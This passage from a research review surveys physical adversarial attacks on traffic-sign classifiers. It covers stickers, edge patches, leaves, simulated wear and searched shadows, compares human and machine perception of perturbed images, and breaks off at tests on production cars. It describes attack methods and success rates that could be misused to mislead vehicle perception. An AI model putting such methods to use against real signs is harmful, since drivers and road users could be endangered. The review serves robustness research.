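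Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, replaced hand cropping with an automatic step that looks for circular outlines in each frame. In a drive-by test at about 10 miles per hour, described in the companion paper *Rogue Signs* (2018), the classifier gave the intended wrong answer in 95.7% of detected frames for altered traffic signs and 56.6% for altered company logos. These rates exclude frames in which the automatic step found nothing, and the altered signs were full posters rather than stickers on a real sign.

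A poster designed to fool one detector may work very poorly on others. Ma and colleagues tested an earlier poster designed for YOLO v3. In simulated scenes, YOLO v3 reported a stop sign 98.6% of the time, but the rates for seven other detectors ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%. Ma and colleagues' own posters did much better on most detectors. Outdoors, the success rate for their stop-sign poster fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night. An attacker who does not know which model a car uses therefore has a harder task than the highest success rates suggest, although *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports misleading a commercial system without access to its workings.

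### Tests on stronger networks

For years, many researchers tested new attacks on the same two small networks from 2017. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, asked whether this had distorted the results. They took three networks designed for traffic signs, including those two, and five general-purpose ones of similar or smaller size. They trained each on both American and German signs, and computed a separate perturbation for each trained network. The perturbations came in two versions, an inconspicuous one in greys meant to look like dirt or graffiti and an openly visible one.

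On image files, they found the general-purpose networks much less vulnerable than the sign networks. Under the inconspicuous attack, the three sign networks classified an American stop sign as Speed Limit 45 with 80% to 95% confidence. Three of the five general-purpose networks made the same error, but with only 31% to 47% confidence. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, two compact designs for phones and similar devices, resisted both versions of the attack. Accuracy on clean signs did not predict these differences, since all eight networks scored above 99% on the American test set.

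The advantage was smaller against visible patterns. Two of the general-purpose networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet, then answered Speed Limit 45 with about 90% confidence. These are also results for individual signs on a computer. Pavlitska and colleagues printed signs only for the three sign networks, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The success rates, in per cent, were:

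| Network | Training signs | Inconspicuous | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (the LISA-CNN design) | American | 100 | 100 |
| Large (the 2017 German design) | American | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| With spatial transformer | American | 0 | 0 |
| Small | German | 1.7 | 39.1 |
| Large | German | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| With spatial transformer | German | 0 | 100 |

The training data mattered as much as the network's design. The inconspicuous attack always worked on the small network trained on American signs, but almost never on a network of the same design trained on German signs. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller size of the American dataset.

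Their printed results also show that tests on image files are a poor guide to how printed stickers perform. On a computer, the spatial transformer network trained on American signs answered Speed Limit 45 with 89% and nearly 100% confidence for two altered images, but neither ever worked when printed. The finding that general-purpose networks are safer therefore still needs a printed test. The attack may also have been weaker than the original. In 2017, stickers succeeded at least 80% of the time against the large network trained on German signs, compared with 2.7% and 4.6% here. Pavlitska and colleagues did not use real photographs when averaging over viewing conditions, which could explain part of the difference.

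In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) found that sticker attacks can also mislead stronger networks. They computed the attacks against the two sign networks from 2017, then tested the altered images on four general-purpose networks that the attacks had not targeted. Two of the four were transformers, a newer type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. On German signs, accuracy fell from 96–99% to 50–67%.

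Pavlitska and colleagues counted only the wrong answer they were aiming for, while MohajerAnsari and colleagues counted every wrong answer. A stronger network may be difficult to steer towards Speed Limit 45 and still fail to recognise the sign. Some of the errors may also have occurred because the stickers hid a digit or part of a pictogram, regardless of their pattern. A comparison with plain stickers of the same size and position would separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the sign.

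### Universal stickers and edge patches

Plain stickers with no computed pattern can mislead LISA-CNN. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for black or white rectangles that would cause errors when placed in the same position on different signs. They digitally added stickers to three Street View images, one each of a stop, a yield and a merge sign. They tried six combinations of one or two stickers on each sign, and the network was wrong in 16 of the 18 cases. Its confidence in the wrong answers ranged from about 23% to over 95%, and the most common wrong answer was "pedestrian crossing".

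The evidence is too weak to call the stickers "universal". Etim and Szefer chose the sticker positions using the same three images on which they report success, so the result does not show that the stickers would work on other signs. They tested only one network, although they expect the idea to apply equally to others. Their search also allowed rectangular stickers up to half the width and half the height of a sign. Stickers that large are closer to ordinary obstruction than to a subtle attack, and a network that fails on them may have been trained on too few partly covered signs.

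Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, took nearly the opposite approach, confining the change to a thin ring around the sign's rim and leaving the digits and symbols clear. They tested four networks on 265 images from a Chinese collection, and their highest success rates on image files were between 80% and 92%. Any wrong answer counted as a success in these attacks. Such a ring hides almost none of the message from a person, so the result is strong evidence that these networks depend on the rim far more than people need to.

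Ji and colleagues then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. All four networks classified the clean versions correctly. The altered signs misled the network they were made for in 78.3% of photographs and the other three in 43.3% to 51.7%. They misled the networks less often as distance increased. An A4 sheet at 1.5 metres takes up about as much of the image as a full-sized sign several metres away, so the test covers only the last part of a driver's approach.

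The edge patches also complicate the claim that general-purpose networks are safer. Their highest success rate on image files, 92%, was against a version of MobileNet, although a related network had resisted Pavlitska and colleagues' attacks. The success rate against the network based on the 2017 German design was 84%, within the range for the general-purpose networks, and patches computed for the other three networks transferred poorly to it. How vulnerable a network looks evidently depends on the type of attack, the intended error and the training data as well as on its design.

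### Who checked that people are unaffected

These attacks matter mainly if people do not react to them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls the stop-sign stickers "far from subtle" and points out that it would be easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. The best reply to this objection is that someone would probably report a missing sign, whereas stickers that look like ordinary graffiti might stay up for months. This assumes that people see nothing suspicious in the stickers and still read the sign correctly.

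Eykholt and colleagues reasoned that graffiti is so common that people would ignore stickers resembling it, but they did not test this on anyone. *ShapeShifter* makes a more cautious prediction, that people would notice its patterns but probably not be fooled by them. Sitawarin and colleagues described their altered signs as looking benign to human observers, and measured this by the average change in pixel values. Ji and colleagues used four formulas that compare the altered image with the original, some of them designed to imitate human vision. Such formulas can estimate how visible a change is, but not whether a driver would still read the sign correctly.

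Some researchers did test people, but on other questions. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) describes a test in which 130 people judged whether altered images looked "natural and realistic". They said yes to 80.7% of images with camouflaged perturbations and 19.0% of those with a conventional patch, but they were not asked what the images showed. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered photographs with clean ones and picked out the altered one only 4.2% of the time. This is good evidence that experts can miss a faint patch on a screen. But Eykholt and colleagues had warned that cameras may fail to register very faint changes to a real object, so a patch that people cannot see may not work on a road.

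Ma and colleagues tested people with fake stop signs, which raises the reverse question of whether people see a sign where there is none. To test the effect of stickers on a real sign, researchers could show people clean and altered signs for as long as a driver might glance at them, and ask them to identify each one. Most people would probably still read STOP, given how well readers recover damaged words, but they might take longer or make more mistakes. Either result would contradict the claim that people are unaffected.

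## Wear, shadow, leaves and ordinary obstruction

Most altered signs result from ordinary causes, such as fading in the sun, overgrown branches and stickers put on for fun, rather than from attacks. A classifier may read almost all of these signs correctly and still fail if someone searches for the patch of dirt or shadow that it handles worst. Researchers have measured both average and worst-case performance, which is why some of their results seem to conflict.

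### What each alteration removes and adds

*A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) grades the condition of road signs, rating a crooked or warped sign as moderately damaged and a sign behind dense foliage or a pole as severely affected. Pictures of real damage are scarce. Of the 706 damaged signs in the paper's training data, 300 were intact signs with artificial damage added, and the researchers had photographed only 89 themselves.

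The common alterations affect different features of a sign. The table's last column is inferred from how signs are designed, since hardly anyone has tested it.

| Alteration | Removes | Adds | What a person could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Colour and some contrast | Very little | Outline, word or symbol |
| Rust, dirt and peeling | Parts of the symbol or border | Cracks and irregular patches | Outline, remaining strokes |
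| Shadow | Brightness in one area | An edge between light and dark | Everything printed on the sign |
| Glare or a patch of light | Contrast inside the patch | A bright shape with its own edge | Outline, anything outside the patch |
| Leaf or sticker | Whatever lies under it | Its own outline and colour | Outline, uncovered strokes, the road |
| Branches | Scattered pieces of the sign | Many small edges | Pieces seen through the gaps, the road |

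### Average and worst-case accuracy

Let C(x, a) be 1 if a classifier correctly reads image x after alteration a, and 0 if it does not. There are two ways to turn this into a score:

average accuracy = average over x and a of C(x, a)

worst-case accuracy = average over x of [minimum over a of C(x, a)]

If a sticker causes an error in 2% of the possible positions on every sign, average accuracy is 98%. But someone who tries 100 random positions on a sign will find one that causes an error with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so worst-case accuracy is 13% at best. If the classifier instead misreads 2% of signs wherever the sticker goes, and no others, average and worst-case accuracy are both 98%. A classifier with 98% average accuracy can therefore have almost any worst-case accuracy up to 98%.

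In *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues tested two networks trained on German signs, which had 99.0% and 97.4% accuracy on the ordinary test set. They counted an image as robust only if the network labelled it correctly under every variation tried. At least 93.9% of images passed when the variation was random noise, rotation or a uniform change in brightness. The networks were much less robust when brightness could vary across the sign, as it does in patchy sunlight. Their robustness to a single generic sticker, which could vary in position, size and angle, was "very low indeed".

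Combined alterations can cause more failures than their separate effects would suggest. In one case tested by Berghoff and colleagues, the network still recognised 94.7% of images after shifting and 93.0% after rescaling, but only 85.5% after both. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 88%. The researchers had trained their networks with limited resources and expected carmakers' models to do better.

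### Ordinary stickers in random and chosen places

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich, got a seemingly opposite result in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022). They trained 11 networks on German signs and added pictures of ordinary stickers to five types of sign, matching each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to the photograph. Accuracy hardly fell with up to five randomly placed stickers covering up to about 20% of the sign.

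The results changed when the researchers chose the positions by search. They tried every sticker in the pool at 100 random positions, kept the sticker and position that raised the network's loss the most, and repeated the process for the next sticker. Accuracy on the children-crossing sign fell almost to zero with two or three stickers. The two studies are compatible, since random stickers seldom cause errors but most signs have some position where a sticker does.

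The researchers also tried placing stickers on the peaks of an input-gradient map. The stickers covered almost the same area, and they caused more errors than random placement but fewer than the trial-and-error search, so the map showed some of the important regions but was less effective than the search at locating them.

They then put stickers on real signs and filmed them from a car, starting 50 metres away. For comparison, they tested a general-purpose adversarial patch and stickers made with the method behind the 2017 stop-sign attack. The table gives the percentage of frames that the networks classified correctly:

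| | 30 km/h | Yield | Stop | No entry | Children crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 97.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Adversarial patch | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 |
| 2017 method | 29.2 | 67.1 | 100 | 72.0 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary stickers, searched positions | 0.7 | 2.6 | 100 | 5.2 | 0.7 |

The ordinary stickers covered the least area, 18% of the sign on average, but impaired recognition the most. Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that hiding a distinctive part of the sign matters more than the pattern printed on the sticker. They suspect that the 2017 method succeeded partly because its patterns happened to cover such parts. That would help explain why sticker attacks cause errors in networks they were not designed for. But the researchers based this explanation on looking at the results, and they tested only two or three hand-picked networks on each sign.

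The distinctive part of the 30 km/h sign is the digit 3, and on the children crossing sign it is the small group of figures in the centre. The stop sign has no single distinctive part, because its word and its outline each distinguish it from every other German sign, and the search found no common weak spot on it. Different networks also share these weak spots. Stickers positioned to mislead one network, ResNet18, reduced the average accuracy of all 11 to 30%.

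Some of these errors are weak evidence that people and machines differ. A driver who sees a red ring with a sticker over the first digit knows that the sign is a speed limit, but may have to guess which one from the type of road. The yield sign is better evidence. It is the only German sign shaped like a downward-pointing triangle, and stickers over a fifth of its surface cannot hide that outline, so a person would almost certainly still recognise it, yet the networks misread it in 97% of frames.

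The stop sign got a perfect score, whereas the 2017 stickers misled networks, but those networks were much weaker. The stop sign's redundant features seem to protect it only if the network has learned to use them.

### Leaves and branches

In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) searched for positions where a single leaf would cause a sign to be misclassified. They digitally placed a maple, oak or poplar leaf on five pictures of American signs, varying its position, angle and size (10% to 50% of the sign's area). LISA-CNN, the small network from the 2017 experiment, misclassified 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf.

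The pattern resembles the one for stickers. The network misread the pedestrian-crossing, merge and right-turn signs with every kind of leaf. All three are yellow diamonds that differ only in the symbol, and the wrong answers were always other warning signs. The network never misread the yield sign, and it misread the stop sign only when the maple leaf was on it, classifying it as a pedestrian crossing with 59% confidence. People would probably also struggle to identify a yellow diamond with a large leaf over its symbol, although they would know it was a warning sign.

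A combination counted as a success if any position, size and angle produced an error. The paper does not report how many positions produced an error, which is needed to estimate the danger from a leaf that lands by chance. Etim and Szefer also found that the successful leaves changed the average brightness along the picture's edges by 7.5%, compared with 3.7% for the unsuccessful ones. But every merge picture is in the successful group and every yield picture is in the unsuccessful group, so the signs rather than the leaves may explain the difference.

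Real obstruction can cause errors even when nobody has searched for a way to fool the model. For *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Shaiakhmetov and colleagues (2025) had volunteers photograph city signs, some partly hidden by branches, billboards and other objects. A model trained on 11,000 pictures of fully visible signs correctly identified 95% of visible signs and 64% of obstructed ones. It did especially badly when more than 50–60% of the sign was hidden.

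Training on obstructed signs helps, but the realism of the obstruction matters. *Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning* reports that training on randomly covered speed limit signs improved one network's accuracy by 17% when 61–70% of the sign was hidden. Gimaletdinova and colleagues trained models on signs with artificial squares and stripes, and these models were 55% to 82% accurate on real obstructions. Their best network, which was also trained on real examples, reached 99% on their mixed collection. They do not mention keeping all photographs of the same physical sign in either the training set or the test set, as the German benchmark did, so the 99% may be too high.

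### Simulated wear

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, most clearly compare natural damage with damage found by searching for changes that fool a classifier. They trained an image generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones to add rust, cracks, fading and dirt to a clean sign. A list of numbers controls the type of damage. The search changed these numbers in up to 15 steps of increasing strength, trying 30 candidates at each step, until the classifier made a mistake.

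Damage patterns found by search misled eight networks an average of 91% of the time on a mixed collection of signs and 93% on a subset of German signs. Real damage caused far fewer errors. A network with ordinary training correctly classified 90.1% of real damaged signs, and adding simulated damage to its training raised this to 95.4%. The same kind of training raised ResNet-18's accuracy on damage found by search from 4.6% to only 50.7% on the mixed collection, and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the German signs. Testing only with real worn signs would therefore make the problem seem nearly solved.

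Damage found by searching on one network misled other networks less often. The rate was 45% to 64% on the mixed collection and 28% to 41% on the German signs. The damage's effect therefore depends partly on weaknesses specific to the network used in the search.

The researchers also printed a clean and a damaged 50 km/h sign and photographed them indoors and outdoors from various distances and angles. The classifier read the clean sign correctly and misread the damaged one, so the effect can survive printing. However, the researchers report example photographs of one sign rather than a success rate.

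It is also unclear how often people could still read the signs despite the damage found by the search. The researchers set the maximum strength of the damage so that about 98% of attacks would succeed, and estimated realism with a formula that compares the damaged image with the original. They asked 32 people to rate how natural the pictures looked, but did not ask them to read the signs. The average rating was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for real signs. A rusty 80 sign that has lost part of its first digit can look natural and still be hard to tell from a 30.

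### Shadows and patches of light

Shadows are a better test of the difference between people and machines, because a shadow hides no ink. A simple filter shows how it can still mislead a network. Suppose the filter's left half has weights that add up to W and its right half has weights that add up to −W. On a plain background of brightness v, the two halves cancel out. If a shadow multiplies the brightness on the right by s, the response becomes:

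Wv − Wsv = Wv(1 − s)

With s = 0.4, the filter responds to the shadow's edge 60% as strongly as it would to a printed border between white and black. A network that relies on local edges may therefore classify the shadow's edge as part of a digit or symbol, although people usually recognise the shadow.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues, whose sticker results on current general-purpose networks appear above, also tested searched shadows and patches of light on German signs. The percentages correct were:

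| Network | Clean | Light | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 75.8 | 61.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 | 73.8 | 56.7 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 99.5 | 75.6 | 71.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 99.0 | 71.1 | 68.1 |

The researchers designed the shadows and lights to mislead a different network, so these are not worst-case scores. Irshad and colleagues searched for shadows on each of their eight networks directly, and misled them 73% of the time on average on German signs. *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (Hsiao and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates above 70% for patterns of sunlight, headlights and torchlight that were found by searching and tested on image files.

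*Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared how digital shadows, light patches and simulated obstructions affected specialised sign networks and general-purpose ones, using two image collections, the German benchmark and PTSD. Networks with spatial transformers were the most robust, particularly against shadows and light. The reason is not obvious, since these modules change an image's geometry and not its brightness, but they may help the network focus on the part of the sign that matters. However, Pavlitska and colleagues' visible printed stickers always misled one such network.

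*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and Smith, 2022) provides more direct evidence that the way a network takes in brightness is part of the problem. The researchers gave a network extra versions of each picture that recorded either its edges or whether each pixel was lighter or darker than its neighbours. A wide shadow changes the lighter-or-darker version very little except at the shadow's boundary. With edge maps, robust accuracy against searched shadows on German signs reached 78%, compared with 25% for simple adversarial training, and accuracy on clean signs stayed at 98%.

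A car sees a sign in many frames, so it could go with the majority of its readings and ignore an occasional error. This works less well if a shadow stays in place. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, counted a sequence as misread if the network misread at least a set number of its frames. Their shadows caused the network to misread 52.3% to 87.5% of sequences, depending on the threshold and the type of shadow.

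Drivers would not necessarily meet these shadows. Participants in the wear study gave shadows found by search an average of 1.66 out of 5 for naturalness, the lowest rating of any method they saw. But the shadow of a pole or branch moves across a sign every day, and its path changes with the seasons. It passes through many positions without anyone searching for them, so if a few of those positions cause errors, the sign may be misread for a few minutes at a time.

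### People and machines on the same obstructed signs

The only direct comparison of people and machines on obstructed signs seems to be Soza and Lu's MIT coursework, *Proficiency of Machine-Vision Systems in Identifying Road Signs in Non-Optimal Conditions*. They took 64 photographs of signs in shadow or behind foliage around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Forty-seven people saw each photograph for half a second and chose from 17 types of sign. The participants were right 92.9% of the time, and had the most trouble with signs that were both far away and behind branches.

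The machine's detector found 72% of the signs, and a small classifier trained to resist shadows correctly labelled 88.9% of those, so the machine got about 64% of all the signs right. When the students cropped the missed signs by hand, the classifier labelled all of them correctly, which brought the total to 92%, about the same as people.

So in this test the machine mostly failed to find the signs and seldom misread them. Obstruction may not be the reason. The students had trained each detector on only about 400 pictures, one set of which was German, and many of their own photographs showed signs from closer or at other angles than a car's camera would. They also left nine photographs out of the comparison because the classifier did not cover that type of sign, and the rest showed only 11 physical signs. The result is a reason to run a larger test, but it is weak evidence about current systems.

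Equal accuracy, even in a large test, would not show that people and networks cope with obstruction in the same way. Coggan and Tong, at Vanderbilt University, compared how well 30 people and several convolutional networks recognised everyday objects behind nine kinds of obstruction, including bars and splashes of mud. Training the networks on artificial obstructions made them more accurate but made their pattern of accuracy less like people's.

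## Whether people are influenced by the same perturbations

If a perturbation that misleads a classifier had no effect on people, that would be strong evidence that people and classifiers use different features. Researchers have tested this since 2018 and seem to disagree, partly because they have asked three different questions. For the stickered stop sign, the first would be whether people who know that a machine misread the sign can guess that the machine answered "speed limit". The second would be whether the stickers make the sign look even slightly more like a speed limit sign to people, and the third would be whether anyone mistakes it for one. Most of the experiments used everyday objects, animals or handwritten digits on a screen, and none used real signs on a road.

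### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told online volunteers about a machine that labels pictures, sometimes surprisingly, and showed them pictures that a network had mislabelled. In seven of the eight experiments, the volunteers tried to guess the network's label. Some pictures were abstract patterns that the network had labelled with high confidence as a bagel or a pinwheel. Others showed recognisable objects with a perturbation added.

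The experiment most relevant to speed limits used 100 handwritten digits. Earlier researchers had altered up to 14% of the pixels in each so that a network misread it. Volunteers had to choose among the nine incorrect digits, and 89% of them picked the network's answer more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can often anticipate a machine's errors, and that people and machines may share more features than those errors suggest.

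Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to counting people in this way, because someone who barely beats chance counts as much as someone who always matches the machine. In two of the experiments, volunteers labelled 48 pictures from a list of 48 labels, so a person who guesses will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone had counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. For blindfolded volunteers this gives:

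P(two or more matches) + ½ P(one match) ≈ 0.26 + ½ × 0.37 ≈ 0.45

So 45% of people who saw nothing would seem to agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people matched it. The table gives both measures for all eight experiments, in per cent:

| Pictures | Choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
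| Patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterns | 48 labels | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Patterns, asking "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Coloured static | Eight pictures for one label | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a patch in one corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
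| Objects with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

With the digits, people guessed the machine's answer only about 16 times in 100, compared with 11 for blind guessing. Most of them had picked up some clue to the answer. People did much better with the corner patches, which are the most like stickers. However, these patches sometimes looked like small versions of the wrong object, which would make the answer easy to guess.

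Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In one, 200 people saw ten of the abstract patterns and chose from four labels for each. When the wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of the patterns, against 25% by chance. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the wrong labels also suited the picture. For example, the network called a pattern with a bright orange curve a volcano, and the other options were lighter, missile and table lamp. The network had chosen from a thousand labels with more than 99% confidence. People were apparently ruling out labels that didn't fit a colour or a curve, then guessing among the rest.

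Agreement also depended on the picture. For each label, the researchers compared the pattern that people found most like the object with the one they found least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar patterns and below chance for the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. With newly made pictures of coloured static, agreement was at chance overall and was not above chance for any single picture.

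The researchers picked those competing labels because they suited the pictures, so 28.5% is no more a natural measure of agreement than 49.8%. Their new experiments also used only patterns and static. They rely on a reanalysis of the original data for perturbations added to recognisable things, which matter more for signs, and that reanalysis is convincing about the digits.

People can evidently guess some of a machine's errors, but this is weak evidence that people and machines use the same features to recognise things. Failing to guess an error doesn't prove that they use different features either. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher very faint perturbations, and suggest that this may be due to the limits of human eyesight. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make errors when an object's colours or pose change, and people can easily see those changes. Stickers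 on a stop sign are visible too, so poor eyesight can't explain why people and classifiers react to them differently.

Zhou and Firestone also point out that people can think a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot make that distinction. Someone might likewise see a hint of a digit in the stickers and still be sure that the sign reads STOP.

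### Small biases in forced choices

A perturbation might influence people even if they cannot guess what it does to a machine. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experimental evidence of this. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) included that experiment as the first of five, so the two papers are not independent.

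In one experiment, 38 people saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and chose between two labels such as "dog" and "cat". The researchers had altered each picture to push networks towards the wrong label. For comparison, they added the same perturbation upside down, which largely removes its effect on networks. People's error rate was roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation.

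The perturbations may have affected people simply by hiding useful parts of the picture, since they changed colour values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. Even with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people had an error rate of 13.5% with the working perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, which suggests that hiding parts of the picture caused some of the effect.

The later experiments used much smaller changes, of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and no time limit. In the most informative one, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture side by side. For a picture of an omelette, the researchers might have altered one copy to make networks answer "cat" and the other to make them answer "truck". They asked which copy looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. Both copies still looked like omelettes, but people had to pick one. *Images altered to trick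 machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

Asking both questions about the same pair answers an objection to the other designs, that people might prefer one copy merely because it is sharper or more distorted. That would give them no reason to prefer it for "cat" and reject it for "truck". However, the questions are close to nonsense, and people may have interpreted them in different ways.

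With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose in the perturbation's direction on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so on 85.3%. A simple model helps to compare these figures. Suppose the perturbation decides the choice on a share q of trials, and the rest are coin tosses:

share in the perturbation's direction = q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 2 × share − 1

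This gives a q of 4% for people and about 71% for the network. Each person made 96 choices, not counting attention checks. At a rate of 52%, about 50 of those would be in the predicted direction, compared with the 48 expected by chance, a difference too small to detect in one person. The effect is statistically clear only because hundreds of people took part. It grew with the size of the change. Averaged over all four sizes, people chose in the predicted direction on 55% to 57% of trials.

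This kind of bias does not mean that people misread the pictures. Both copies in the forced choice show the same object, so people can base their choice only on the faint difference between them. Drivers never have to choose which of two stop signs looks more like a speed limit sign. When people in a separate test classified single altered pictures, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 levels.

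The bias counts against the strongest version of the claim that people and machines use different features. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that affect both people and machines. These patterns may include the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in networks. If so, people seem to give such features a very small weight, which the word, outline and colour of a real sign would easily outweigh.

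People may also respond more to some kinds of perturbation than to others. In the fifth experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from two kinds of network and preferred those from transformers, which had more visible structure along the edges of objects. This suggests that some of the overlap involves edges and contours, which people are known to use. But the strength of the edges correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16).

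### When people name the wrong object

Larger perturbations can make people name a different object, if an adversarially trained network computes them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect, but those from an adversarially trained network made people choose a different animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

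These changes were not tiny. The researchers measured the size of a perturbation by adding up the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values and taking the square root:

size = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₅₀₅₂₈²)

The results above are for perturbations of size 30, measured with colour values from 0 to 1. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130 on the same measure. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of size 30 changes each colour value by about 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, ten times the smallest change in the forced-choice experiments. At this size, the network can add visible features of another animal, so a person who says "cat" may be correctly describing what the picture now shows.

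Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network did not have this effect, so adversarial training must bring a network's features closer to people's in some respects. But if an attacker used an adversarially trained network to alter a sign, drivers would be more likely to notice the change or misread the sign, which defeats the purpose of an attack meant to affect only machines.

Adversarially trained networks resemble people only to a limited extent in how they categorise pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such networks on 1,008 pictures, each generated so that two of the networks confidently gave it different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. The networks matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, while the majority choice of other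 participants matched them on 85.0% to 86.8%.

The four networks' scores had to average 50%, because every answer matches one network of the pair and contradicts the other. But a network that categorised pictures as people do would have scored about 86%, with the others scoring lower, and none of the four stood out. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, the more robust networks did not agree with people more often.

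Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for pictures close to ordinary photographs. Gaziv and colleagues made limited changes to photographs, whereas these pictures could differ from photographs much more. A network may therefore be sensitive to some of the same changes as people and still classify unfamiliar pictures quite differently.

Machines can also recognise altered images that people can't. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered small photographs so heavily that they looked like coloured noise, but the network used to compute the changes still gave the original label with nearly full confidence. Only five people took part in the pilot test, but a second network, used as an independent viewer, recognised just 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures.

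The closest evidence from pictures of signs also shows machines detecting what most people do not. In Ma and colleagues' survey, 21% of people said that one of the team's fake stop signs was real, while eight detectors reported the fakes as stop signs in an average of 82.7% of simulated scenes. These were fakes, though, rather than real signs with a perturbation added.

For speed limits, research on digits is probably the better guide. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 digits that networks found ambiguous or classified differently, and analysed 116,715 answers from 246 people (*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*). Many of the pictures divided people too, and most answers were one of the two digits the researchers had aimed for. But one network's uncertainty about a picture hardly predicted how much people would disagree about it (a correlation of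 0.08) until the network was trained on human answers, which raised the correlation to 0.74. A network without this training is therefore a poor guide to which worn or altered digits will make drivers hesitate.

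## Altered signs in production cars and the drivers who supervise them

Most of the classifiers and detectors described so far processed one image at a time. A production car's camera records a sign in many frames as the car approaches, and the software combines the results and usually displays the sign to a driver who can also see the road. An altered sign therefore leads to a driving mistake only if the software misreads it and the driver does not correct the error.

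### Published attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested altered signs on four car models from 2023 and 2024 for their paper *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The four come from a list of five (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belongs to which car. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, including one that could read both, which gave the researchers five functions to test.

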